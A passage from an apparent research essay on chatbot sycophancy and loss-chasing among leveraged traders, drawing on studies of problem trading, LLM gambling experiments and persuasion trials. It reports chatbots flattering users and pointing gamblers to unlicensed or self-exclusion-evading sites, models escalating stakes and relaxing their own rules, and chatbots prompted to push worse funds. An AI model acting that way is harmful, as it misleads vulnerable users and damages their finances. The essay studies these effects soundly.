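The simplest form of loss-chasing is to double the stake after every loss. Suppose a trader first stakes 100 dollars on a bet with equal chances of winning or losing the amount staked. The trader doubles the stake after each loss and stops after the first win or the sixth bet, whichever comes first.

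| Bet | Stake | Total loss if this bet also fails | Chance of losing this many in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| 2 | $200 | $300 | 25% |
| 3 | $400 | $700 | 12.5% |
| 4 | $800 | $1,500 | 6.3% |
| 5 | $1,600 | $3,100 | 3.1% |
| 6 | $3,200 | $6,300 | 1.6% |

A win at any point recovers all the earlier losses and leaves a profit of 100 dollars. The trader therefore gains 100 dollars in 63 runs out of 64, or 98.4 percent, and loses 6,300 in the other 1.6 percent. The average result is

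(63/64) × 100 − (1/64) × 6,300 = 0.

No cleverer choice of stakes would improve on this. *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* (2026) states the relevant theorem. Let *X*₀ be a player's starting wealth and *X*_τ the player's wealth on stopping. In a fair game where wealth stays within fixed bounds and the player is certain to stop eventually,

E[*X*_τ] = *X*₀,

where E means the average over all possible outcomes. Doubling changes only how the gains and losses are distributed, replacing frequent small losses with a rare, very large one.

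Trading costs make the average result negative. Each bet is twice as large as the one before and half as likely to happen, so each of the six adds 100 dollars to the average amount staked, for a total of 600 dollars per run. If trading costs 5 percent of the stake, as with the call options in the earlier example, the trader loses an average of 30 dollars per run.

If the trader follows a chatbot that always encourages another bet, there is a 73 percent chance that none of the first 20 runs will lose money. The encouragement also looks right during a losing streak, because a trader who loses the first bet and carries on will finish ahead 31 times out of 32. Carrying on is no better than stopping, since both leave the trader 100 dollars down on average, but a trader who ignores a warning to stop will nearly always be glad of it. If developers used traders' ratings from the end of each evening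 in post-training, they would reward the encouraging chatbot.

With one run every trading day, the trader has an even chance of hitting a six-loss streak within 44 trading days, or about two months. Forty-four successful runs would earn 4,400 dollars, less than one bad run loses. Real trades are not exact coin tosses, and a broker would often end the sequence early by refusing to lend more, but the traders Heimer and colleagues studied had a similar pattern of frequent small gains and occasional large losses.

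### When trading becomes a disorder

Problematic trading is trading that a person cannot control and that harms their finances, health or relationships. There is no agreed way to diagnose it. Someone can chase losses occasionally without having a disorder, and large losses do not always come from chasing.

In *Problematic trading*, Loscalzo, Rogier and Velotti (2025) searched six databases for theoretical work on problematic trading and found 23 papers published between 1995 and 2024. None of the 11 papers from economics, law and sociology treated it as a condition in its own right. Of the 12 from psychology and medicine, ten relied on the idea of behavioural addiction, usually by treating the trading as a kind of gambling. Only four of the 23 described problematic trading as distinct from gambling.

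The definitions in these papers would cover very different people. One is based on a rise in trading volume and another on an income that barely covers transaction costs. Either would include many ordinary customers who merely trade too often. A third describes urges and compulsive checking that impair every part of a person's life, and would cover far fewer people.

Loscalzo and colleagues advise against adopting the gambling criteria by default and recommend in-depth interviews with traders before anyone designs a questionnaire. By contrast, Leong, Yeo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 reports in *Stock and cryptocurrency trading and problem gambling behavior* and concluded that clinicians can apply the criteria for gambling disorder to excessive trading. Roza, Tavares and colleagues (2024), in *Problematic trading*, see too little evidence for a separate diagnosis and suggest adapting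 the gambling criteria to each patient in the meantime. The choice of criteria affects estimates of how common the problem is, because questions written for gamblers may miss problems that only traders have.

The most direct estimate is that about 8 percent of investors meet the criteria for problem gambling in their trading, and around half of these meet the criteria for gambling disorder. *Gambling-Like Day Trading During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Håkansson, Fernández-Aranda and Jiménez-Murcia, 2021) cites this estimate from a 2020 paper based on two surveys of investors, and stresses how little other research exists.

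A survey of 9,245 adults in South Australia produced a similar figure for a different measure. According to Roza and colleagues, 7.6 percent of the day traders surveyed were problem gamblers. More than 90 percent of the day traders also gambled in other ways, so some may have had a problem with poker or sports betting but not with trading. In another survey, about 53 percent of 876 regular gamblers had invested in cryptocurrency. Because these surveys questioned people only once, they cannot show whether speculation causes gambling problems or attracts people who already have them. Clinics' records probably understate how common problematic trading is, since people with the problem rarely seek treatment.

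The cases that reach clinics look a lot like gambling. Roza and colleagues describe eight men who traded excessively. They had small early wins, then chased losses and believed they had more control over the results than they did. The early wins fit Gervais and Odean's model of how beginners become overconfident, though eight patients are far too few to test it.

In mid-2022, after cryptocurrency prices had collapsed, Johnson, Sun and colleagues interviewed 17 traders aged 20 to 32 who said that trading cryptocurrency had caused them problems (*Buy High, Sell Low*, 2023). Fourteen described harm to their mental health, ten to their finances and ten to their relationships. Several felt an urge to recover their losses, and a few called it an addiction. Some had borrowed from friends or family to trade, and one who lost money borrowed from a friend came close to suicide.

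But many of the 17 traded less or stopped after losing money, whereas problem gamblers typically carry on. They did not describe trading to escape stress or boredom, or needing ever larger bets to feel the same excitement, both of which are common among problem gamblers. Thirteen found that taking a break from the market helped. Johnson and colleagues recruited only people with problems, so the interviews cannot measure how common such problems are.

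Most of these traders had heard about cryptocurrency from friends, some of whom promised quick profits. Seven said that support from people close to them helped them cope with losses. A chatbot could conceivably encourage traders to expect quick profits or help them cope with losses.

### One losing evening

The evening described here is invented, and everything it suggests about the chatbot's influence is a hypothesis.

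A trader with a 10,000-dollar account puts up 1,000 dollars to hold 10,000 dollars' worth of bitcoin. A loss limit 2 percent below the purchase price should keep the loss to about 200 dollars. The trader asks a chatbot about the plan. If it approves, the trader might become more certain that the price will rise, and might also think the loss limit is more reliable than it is. In experiments by Heimer and colleagues, people were as willing to start betting with limits they could break as with binding ones, and most of those who could break their limits did.

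Forty minutes later, bitcoin has fallen by 1.8 percent and the paper loss is 180 dollars. The trader writes that this is only noise and asks about moving the limit to 4 percent, which would double the possible loss to 400 dollars. Plenty of traders move their limits without encouragement, but this one is hesitating, so validation could matter most here. A reply saying that experienced traders give good ideas room to work might be enough to persuade them.

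By half past nine the price has fallen by 4 percent and the broker has closed the position. Imas's results suggest that many people would become more cautious now that the loss is realised, but the trader asks how to make the 400 dollars back before bed. A chatbot that accepts this aim and starts planning treats the loss as something still to be recovered. That could undo the calming effect of realising the loss, even if the reply contains no flattery and each suggestion is reasonable in itself.

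The trader then proposes a position of 20,000 dollars, because a 2 percent rise would recover the 400 dollars already lost. This is chasing, because the trader based the size on the loss and not on bitcoin's prospects. An agreeable chatbot might supply reasons to expect a rebound. If the price rises by 2 percent, the trader breaks even for the evening and remembers that the chatbot was right. If it falls by another 2 percent, the evening's loss reaches 800 dollars, four times the planned maximum.

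Around midnight the trader writes about feeling angry and ashamed. Telling the trader that these feelings are natural may help them close the app and go to sleep. But if the chatbot then offers a plan to win the money back in the morning, it could help turn one bad evening into chasing between sessions, the kind the diagnostic criterion describes. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might bring up the 800-dollar loss the next day.

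An agreeable chatbot could also reduce loss-chasing. Typing out a plan takes time, and a trader who half wants to stop may say so, in which case a sycophantic chatbot would presumably agree. Many of the traders whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed had wanted to cut back after losing, so the effect may depend on whether a trader tells the chatbot they want to cut back or to chase the loss.

### Chatbots and gamblers

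Researchers could test these hypotheses by adding a chatbot to the betting game that Heimer and colleagues used. When participants were about to break their own limits, the chatbot would approve, question the decision or say something neutral, and the researchers would count how many went ahead after each response. The closest evidence so far comes from journalists who asked chatbots about gambling.

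Peigné and Portocarrero (2026), in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, report an investigation that Investigate Europe published with the Guardian and other media. Over two weeks, reporters asked seven chatbots in ten European countries about online casinos. In three-quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended sites with no licence in Europe. When reporters asked for sites outside a British scheme that lets people bar themselves from gambling, all seven suggested sites that might fall outside it.

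Some replies included warnings, and Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed sites. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to help with illicit behaviour and offered factual information and lawful alternatives.

Many of the questions were direct requests for such sites, so the chatbots were following instructions rather than agreeing with an opinion. They also recommended unlicensed casinos to reporters who asked only about bonuses and fast payouts. Paulo Dimas of the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese research organisation, blames the large amount of promotional text that illegal operators post online. If Dimas is right, the recommendations come from the models' training data rather than from a tendency to please the user.

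In a smaller test in September 2025, a journalist at the technology site CNET asked ChatGPT and Gemini for betting advice, then asked a question that referred to problem gambling, and then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave it without acknowledging the question in between, according to Tulane University's *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025). Yumei He, a management scientist at Tulane, told CNET that the models had probably given more weight to the first message than to the second. This was one journalist's experience with models that their developers have since replaced. If trading assistants behave the same way, a user who admits to chasing losses might still get help with the next trade soon afterwards.

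*Gabi*, by Weragoda, Sessions and colleagues, describes a therapist-supervised Australian chatbot designed to help gamblers. The researchers studied whether such a service was acceptable and feasible, but did not examine whether a chatbot's agreement affects loss-chasing.

### Language models that raised their own stakes

When an AI agent places the orders, its own response to losses matters as well as the trader's. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six language models play a slot machine, starting each game with 100 dollars. The machine paid three times the stake 30 percent of the time, so the model lost 10 percent of every stake on average. The model could stop at any time, and its best choice was never to play. The stake was fixed at 10 dollars in half the games, while in the other half the model could choose any stake from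 5 to 100 dollars.

The models' bankruptcy rates ranged from 0 to 3.1 percent with fixed stakes and from 5 to 72 percent when the models could choose their stakes.

To measure chasing, Lee and colleagues calculated each stake as a share of the money the model had left. If *r*_t is that share in round *t*, the response to a loss in that round is

max(0, (*r*_{t+1} − *r*_t) / *r*_t),

which counts any decrease as zero. After a single loss, the share rose by 58 percent on average when models chose their stakes, and by 10 percent when stakes were fixed. Some of the rise is arithmetic. A model that bets 10 dollars out of 100, loses, and bets 10 dollars again has gone from 10 percent of its money to 11 percent without changing its behaviour. The models that could choose also raised the share by 28 percent after a win, so a desire to recover losses cannot be the whole explanation.

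A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model that went bankrupt most often, gives clearer evidence of loss-chasing. When the model chose one stake of up to 70 dollars and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5 percent of games, partly because it usually stopped after its first loss. When it could choose a new stake each round, with the same maximum, it went bankrupt in 85 percent. Raising the maximum to 100 dollars made no difference. For this model, being able to change the stake after a loss was more dangerous than being able to choose a large one at the start. A customer who caps the size of an agent's trades would therefore limit each loss but might not prevent a long series of them.

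In another game, the models chose between three losing investments and a safe exit. Asking them to set their own profit target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent, and in almost half of those games the model raised its target while playing. Telling the models to maximise their final balance had no such effect.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe behaviour and do not suggest that the models crave anything. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or are now old. A model that gambles badly also does not necessarily advise people to do the same. The models in the fraud experiment described earlier were much more cautious than people about risky products.

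Nobody seems to have repeated the slot-machine study with current models, but two later experiments are related. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play different characters. The model played a slot machine for 1.1 rounds on average as a rich person with 10,000 dollars and instructions to preserve wealth, and for 37 rounds out of a possible 50 as a poor person with 50 dollars and instructions to take calculated risks. The instructions explain much of this gap. More worryingly, the model's rating of the risk hardly changed in the poor role as results came in. An agent might respond similarly to a customer who writes that they are behind and need to catch up, though Dubedy did not test that.

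*KellyBench* (2026) had newer models bet on matches over a season. Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in three of its five attempts and earned 34 percent in its best. In one failed attempt, it staked 38 percent of its money on thirteen simultaneous bets on the second match day. In another, it relaxed its own rule until it accepted bets it expected to lose. These mistakes look more like poor forecasting and careless staking than loss-chasing, but a customer whose agent made them would still lose money.

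## Whether chatbot advice makes financial decisions worse on balance

The fifth premise is that the useful information in a chatbot's replies does not make up for the harm its agreement does. For ordinary investors, this is the weakest part of the argument. In a large experiment, a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first inclination. After customers of an American investment platform began using its AI assistant, they put more money into index funds, which hold a slice of a whole market. However, neither result comes from people who trade with leverage, and chatbots recommend much riskier portfolios to people who ask for winning shares.

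### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and had each make ten decisions from a pool of thirty. The pool included sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and forecasting a company's earnings. The researchers took all thirty from an earlier study, so they could not pick decisions that suited their hypothesis.

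Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then made their choice without a chatbot. For the rest, they first spent two and a half to four minutes chatting with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, starting with a prewritten message that stated their leaning. In half of these conversations, the chatbot was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. Because some decisions involved no chatbot, the experiment measures the combined effect of flattery and information, which is the subject of the fifth premise.

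Even without the extra instruction, the chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together, though they should have ended up further apart if they had taken this slant at face value. The table gives the gap between their average choices in standard deviations, a measure of how much choices normally vary.

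| | No chatbot | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that favoured the user's leaning | not applicable | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The standard chatbot narrowed the gap between people by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of this effect, so people respond to flattery. But even the more sycophantic chatbot did not widen the gap compared with no advice.

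Part of the 0.22 convergence is probably an artefact, because three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, where random changes of mind pull both groups towards the middle. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' certainty about them, the convergence fell to about 0.13. Ten of the thirty decisions showed convergence that was statistically significant at the 10 percent level or better, and one, how much to pay for coffee, showed divergence. Chance alone would produce one or two in each direction.

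Five of the decisions were financial, and the chatbot's effect on them did not differ significantly from its effect on the others. Two resembled ordinary investing. In one, participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund for a year. In the other, they forecast what $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth in three years. The chatbot did not significantly widen the gap in either.

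Two of the published conversations about the $1,000 show how the chatbots differed. One participant, who leaned towards savings, told the standard chatbot that a 15 percent fall would bother them. The chatbot suggested keeping 80 percent in savings, and the participant put $200 into the fund. Another participant, who leaned towards the fund, got the more sycophantic chatbot, which praised their willingness to take risk. When this participant asked what to do if the market did badly, the chatbot recommended diversifying and reviewing the portfolio regularly, neither of which the task allowed. The participant put $650 into the fund. Both choices may have been sensible, but only the first participant got help thinking about a loss.

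### Why slanted advice can still help

On questions with a correct answer, talking to the standard chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also became more confident that they had chosen well, whether or not there was a correct answer. This is consistent with Croom's finding that chatting raised investors' opinion of their own ability. Here, though, participants had some reason to be more confident, at least on the questions with correct answers, but their confidence may have grown by more than their accuracy justified.

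Conlon and Schwardmann think the conversations helped because they contained information. Choices converged more when the chatbot raised more objections, stated more facts or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. They also suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it.

The trader in the earlier example heard five arguments for a price jump and three against, and went from 50 to 69 percent sure. That split is about the standard chatbot's usual slant. A trader who knew this would learn nothing from five to three, and would treat four to four as weak evidence against a jump. The same trader would misread a chatbot that usually gave six to two, mistaking its ordinary replies for encouragement. This would explain why extra sycophancy had an effect when the usual amount did not. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less, which fits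 the idea that experience teaches people to discount flattery, although frequent users may differ in other ways.

This seems to conflict with the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which even users warned about sycophancy could become convinced of something false. But the simulated conversations lasted up to 100 rounds, while the real ones averaged about nine messages in total.

Convergence is also an imperfect measure of better decisions. If a chatbot with a bullish default persuaded everyone to put another $100 into shares, the gap between the two groups would not change. People whose first inclination was right make worse decisions when a chatbot pulls them towards the middle. The improvement in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the advice helped, but it comes from questions such as tax calculations, where a language model has an obvious advantage.

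### Users' appetite for flattery

Chatbots could still become more harmful if users preferred more flattery and developers supplied it. In this experiment, participants slightly preferred less flattery. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this last difference is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

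Cheng and colleagues had found that people rated approving replies more highly than disapproving ones. Both results make sense if people like some approval and current chatbots already supply about as much as they want. When the researchers sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including several that were current in September 2026, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less slanted than the experiment's standard chatbot, and there was no significant trend since 2024. This test covered only first replies, so it provides little evidence about how a conversation might end.

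Of 249 researchers surveyed in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85 percent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82 percent also expected it to push people apart, and only 10 percent expected convergence as large as the actual result. The survey mentioned sycophancy before asking for these forecasts, which may have made it seem more important. Even so, most of the researchers surveyed seem to have assumed, as in the five-premise argument, that agreeable replies lead to worse decisions, and they were wrong about the decisions in this study.

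### Investors whose chats and trades could be matched

People may treat their savings differently from a decision worth a few dollars. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, used data from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform, that link investors' conversations with its AI assistant to their trades. Mezzi introduced the assistant, which is based on ChatGPT and Gemini, in November 2024. Baldinger was an unpaid contractor for Mezzi and reports no financial interest in it. Gupta (2026) gives further results from the research in *Your Portfolio on AI*. Gupta supervised Baldinger's doctorate, so this account is well informed but not independent.

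Because investors started using the assistant at different times, Baldinger could compare changes in new users' purchases with changes in other investors' purchases over the same period. Index funds' share of new purchases, relative to individual stocks, rose by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta puts this increase at about 23 percent of the earlier level, which implies a rise from roughly 33 to 41 percent. The shift began in the month people adopted the assistant, with no sign of it beforehand, and was still present nine months later.

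Timing alone cannot rule out every other cause. Someone who decides to put their finances in order might use an AI assistant and buy an index fund in the same month, without the assistant having influenced the purchase.

A change that Mezzi made in December 2025 provides a better test. The platform rewrote its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives before each question, to encourage it to recommend specific shares and funds. Mezzi reversed the change in January 2026. The percentage of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18 to 33, then fell to 6. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points under the new instructions and fell by 8 after the reversal. Customers had not chosen the change, so a personal resolution to invest better could not explain the shift toward funds. However, people also trade for other reasons at the turn of the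 year, such as tax, so the result would be more convincing if it were repeated at another time of year.

The assistant also recommended funds to investors who had not asked about them. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5 percent of their messages, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18 percent of its answers. When investors had not named an investment, about 90 percent of its buy recommendations were for funds. A chatbot that only told investors what they wanted to hear would have recommended more individual shares, which made up most of their purchases.

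Gupta reports that investors acted within ten trading days on 36 percent of the answers that recommended buying something, though some may have intended to buy it anyway. Investors were more likely to follow recommendations that referred to their existing holdings, while other personal details made no detectable difference. Advice about a person's own shares may be harder to ignore than generic advice to buy index funds, which has been around for decades without persuading everyone.

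### What better diversification is worth

Baldinger estimates the financial benefit using return loss, the expected return an investor gives up by holding a poorly diversified portfolio. Suppose an index fund is expected to earn 5 percent a year more than cash, with returns that typically vary by 16 percentage points. A handful of shares has the same expected return, but its returns vary by 24 points. An investor willing to take that much risk could hold one and a half times as much of the fund and expect to earn 7.5 percent more than cash. The return loss is therefore 2.5 percentage points a year.

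The assistant reduced return loss by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the investors with the least diversified portfolios. On a $10,000 account, that is $43 or $101 a year. The second figure is more relevant to speculators, whose portfolios are also likely to be poorly diversified.

These estimates are of expected returns, and return loss does not include trading costs. At the earlier example's cost of 0.3 percent, a round trip of the whole account costs 30 dollars, so four extra round trips a year would more than cancel the benefit even for the least diversified investors. The assistant seems to have done more good than harm for someone who buys a fund and keeps it, which contradicts the fifth premise, but a daily trader could lose much more from a little more overtrading than they gain from better diversification.

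### How the question changes the advice

Chatbots give much less sensible advice when people ask them to beat the market. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected share recommendations from several language models every day. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies, favouring shares that had recently risen and were expensive relative to the companies' accounting value. They chose companies mainly by how much media attention each received.

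According to Altiorem's summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, the researchers began in August 2025 and used versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Some prompts asked for a portfolio of shares to beat a market index over the next year, and others asked the model to manage a portfolio actively. The researchers recorded each recommendation before they knew the outcome, so a model could not do well just because its training text included the results.

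The portfolios did not earn significantly higher returns than similar shares. They did not clearly do worse either, but about a year of data is too little to detect a small difference. The harm Baldinger measured is more certain, since investors who hold a few popular companies take on risk they could have avoided with a fund.

Differences in the questions people asked help explain why the two studies reached different results. Someone who asks for shares that will beat the market has already ruled out a fund that tracks it. Mezzi's customers often asked more open questions, and the assistant usually responded to those by suggesting a fund. Tests in which people describe themselves rather than request stock tips also give favourable results. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) gave 32 models the profiles of 64 investors and found that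 the models could generally recommend portfolios that suited the investors.

*AI Financial Advice* (2026) put questions written by a representative sample of people to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen if people followed its advice for life. The advice would have led more people to own diversified funds and to keep larger savings buffers. GPT-5.2 also recommended different proportions of shares to men and women, and two-thirds of that difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts.

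How a speculator phrases a question probably matters at least as much. Someone who types "Which calls should I buy before Thursday's earnings?" has already settled on short-dated options. A chatbot that answers helpfully may never mention that the trader would be better off buying nothing. This need not be sycophancy, since the chatbot might give a neutral researcher the same answer, but it encourages the trader just as sycophancy would. Having a chatbot may also change what people ask. In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm and colleagues found that chatbot access strengthened people's tendency to seek confirmation of their existing views.

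### A chatbot with an interest in the answer

Mezzi changed what its customers bought by rewriting an instruction they could not see. The change favoured funds, but an operator could just as easily push customers towards a worse product. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg tested this at the University of Bayreuth in Germany with a choice that always had a right answer (*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, 2026).

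Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary index but charged different fees. One took 2 units from each purchase and 9 percent of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3 percent. If *x* is the amount invested per period, *b* the purchase fee and *a* the final fee, the better fund is the one with the larger value of

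(*x* − *b*)(1 − *a*).

For someone investing 45 units, the first fund gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 and the second gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.8, so the first is better. For someone investing 100, the values are 89.2 and 91.2, so the second is better. Market gains and losses multiply both values equally, so they cannot change which fund is better.

Of the participants who received no advice, 64 percent chose the better fund. The others could discuss the choice with either a human adviser or a chatbot, GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had randomly assigned to promote one of the funds. The human advisers earned a bonus if their client chose the fund they were promoting.

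| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, described neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, described as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than the lay advisers in both directions. Its advantage over the professionals is less certain because only 200 investors had a professional adviser. Participants with the bank's chatbot knew that someone playing the bank might earn a bonus from their choice, but this did not make the chatbot less persuasive.

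Some financial knowledge did not protect people either. Participants who invested at least 67 units, for whom the fund with the lower final fee was better, tended to have higher financial literacy. On their own, 88 percent chose correctly, but only 48 percent did when the neutrally described chatbot promoted the other fund. Greubel and colleagues note that many of these participants may have simply picked the fund with the lower management fee, a rule of thumb that happened to give the right answer.

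These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people correct for a chatbot's bias, unless the kind of bias matters. People who tell a chatbot which choice they are leaning towards know that flattery will favour that choice. Participants who knew that a bank had an interest did not know which fund it preferred, so they could not tell which way to correct. A customer of a brokerage app might be in the same position, especially if the app's instructions favour more trading rather than a particular product.

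Choosing the wrong fund in the Bayreuth experiment cost a person investing 45 units only about 3 percent of the fund's final value. People might check more carefully with more at stake, and outside an experiment they could ask another chatbot. The experiment is not evidence that brokers instruct their chatbots this way, but it means that the good results from Mezzi's customers depend partly on Mezzi and would not necessarily carry over to a platform with other aims.

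### A leveraged trader after a loss

The people in these studies were mostly making calm decisions about ordinary investments. The invented trader described earlier has just lost $400 on bitcoin and wants to open a $20,000 position to win it back. For several reasons, a chatbot may not help this trader as much as it helped the people in the studies.

If chatbots improve decisions by supplying information, they should help most when people lack it. The participants who chased losses in the betting experiment by Heimer and colleagues already knew the exact odds, so a chatbot could not have told them anything new about the bets. The trader with the bitcoin loss may also know that the larger position is a bad idea.

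Convergence could also be harmful here. Suppose two traders have each lost 400 dollars, and one is inclined to close the app while the other is inclined to open the 20,000-dollar position. If a chatbot narrows the gap between them by a fifth, moving both equally, the first opens a position of 2,000 dollars and the second one of 18,000. The second trader is chasing losses slightly less, but the first has started to chase them. A compromise is often reasonable for a saver choosing between cash and a stock fund, but the trader who wanted to stop after a loss was already right.

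A trader can also argue with a chatbot all evening, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann limited each conversation to four minutes and participants started afresh with the next decision. In the fraud experiment, some models gave way under pressure and others did not, so the result depends a good deal on which chatbot the trader uses.

The mood of a conversation might also affect the advice. In Zheng (2026), *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, language models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images made them choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often, but hardly changed their estimates of the chance that it was good. A chatbot could therefore give a sensible forecast and still recommend a bet that the forecast does not support. If messages have the same effect as images, an excited trader on a winning streak might get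 riskier advice than an angry one who has just lost. EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026) reports that, in a CFA Institute study of nine OpenAI models, the framing of a question had some of its strongest effects in hypothetical cases about drawdowns, which are falls from an earlier peak. Neither study tested whether investors would follow the altered advice.

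Some of the favourable evidence may still apply to speculators. The least diversified investors gained most from Mezzi's assistant, and chatbots were more cautious about risky products than human advisers in the fraud experiment. Late at night, the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice. A chatbot could improve how a speculator invests their long-term savings while doing little to improve their next trade after a loss, or making it worse. For most speculators, the harm from worse trades could easily outweigh the benefit to their savings, because a single leveraged position can lose more in an evening than better diversification would earn in years.

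### A trial with active traders

A randomised trial could test the fifth premise on the people it matters most for. A broker would recruit several thousand customers who trade options or leveraged products at least weekly, excluding anyone with signs of a gambling disorder. Researchers would randomly assign each customer to one version of the app for six months.

| Group | What the app offers |
|---|---|
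| No assistant | The usual help pages and company information |
| Fixed text | Written answers to traders' questions, with no conversation |
| Standard assistant | A current chatbot with its usual instructions |
| Less sycophantic assistant | The same chatbot and data, with training or instructions to give the same assessment whichever way the trader leans |

Comparing the standard assistant with no assistant would measure the overall effect of having a chatbot, including its information and its agreement. Comparing the two assistants would isolate the effect of agreement, if the researchers checked that both gave equally accurate information. The fixed-text group would show whether conversation itself makes traders overconfident, as Croom's experiments suggest. The trial would reduce sycophancy because increasing it for people who trade with borrowed money would be hard to justify.

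Profits are the obvious outcome to measure, but they vary so much that the trial could easily miss a real effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups at the 5 percent threshold, the number of traders needed in each group is about

*n* = 15.7 × (*σ*/*δ*)²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. If traders' returns over the six months had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 2,800 people per group. Detecting one of 0.43 points, the size of Baldinger's average effect, would take about 136,000.

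Trading costs as a share of the account probably vary less. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 1 point. The researchers could also count how often traders moved a loss limit further away, and compare the size of their next position after a loss and after a gain. Everyone would estimate their chance of making money before a sample of trades, so the researchers could compare confidence with results. They would still report returns after costs, because a trader who pays more to trade may also be choosing better trades.

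The researchers would have to decide in advance how to study late nights and losing streaks. They should compare everything traders in each group did in, say, the two hours after a loss, whether or not they opened the chatbot. Comparing only the conversations traders had at those times would not be enough, because the kind of assistant might affect who wanted to talk. For example, a trader whose chatbot had discouraged the last trade might not consult it about the next one.

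Some traders without an assistant would use ChatGPT on their phones, which would make the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller. A survey could measure how common this was. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if one group was losing much more than the others.

If traders with the standard assistant did better after costs than those without one, the fifth premise would be false for them, even if the less sycophantic assistant did better still. If they did worse, and the less sycophantic assistant eliminated most of the difference, the trial would support the argument that agreement causes the harm. If traders lost equally with both assistants, that would suggest another cause, such as the ease of finding another trade.

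## What an assistant could do to reduce harm

A developer or broker could make several changes, such as using the less sycophantic assistant from that trial. Some changes only alter what the assistant writes, and traders might never notice them. Others add friction (a deliberate delay, question or extra step before a risky action) or block the action altogether. Researchers have mostly tested the gentler measures on chatbots rather than on traders. The best evidence that people lose less money comes from limits on leverage and phone calls to heavy gamblers, neither of which involves a chatbot.

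### Answers that depend less on the trader's opinion

Developers have been trying to train sycophancy out of language models for several years. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that extra training on artificial examples made models less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as a wrong sum. The method worked best when the training data excluded claims that the model could not already identify as true or false. This limits its use for trading advice, because a model can calculate that the trader's calls break even at 106 dollars but cannot reliably predict whether the share will reach that price by Friday.

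An assistant should ignore pressure, such as a trader insisting that they know the share well, but respond to evidence, such as news that the company has postponed its results. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to do both. They split the usual single reward into five, for resisting pressure, sticking to the information supplied, staying consistent, avoiding empty agreement and getting the facts right. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. On one test, in which users hinted at an answer, it fell by up to 17 points, although the training had not included such hints.

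*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give way to users may also fail to revise its answers when it should. Such a chatbot might keep objecting to a bet that prices will fall, even after the trader has explained that it protects shares they already own. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on examples with misleading user preferences mixed in, but similar preferences still lowered its accuracy on questions about company filings.

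Changing the user's message may be easier than retraining the model. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how phrasing affects sycophancy. It used 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, each also rewritten as ten statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions. Their replies to the statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy on average, and higher still when the user claimed to be convinced.

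Dubois and colleagues then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another saw only the question. On the scale of the researchers' statistical analysis, that version reduced sycophancy nearly three times as much as the plain instruction did. The trader's message about the calls might become "Is it a good idea to spend 1,000 dollars on one-week calls at 105 when the share costs 100?"

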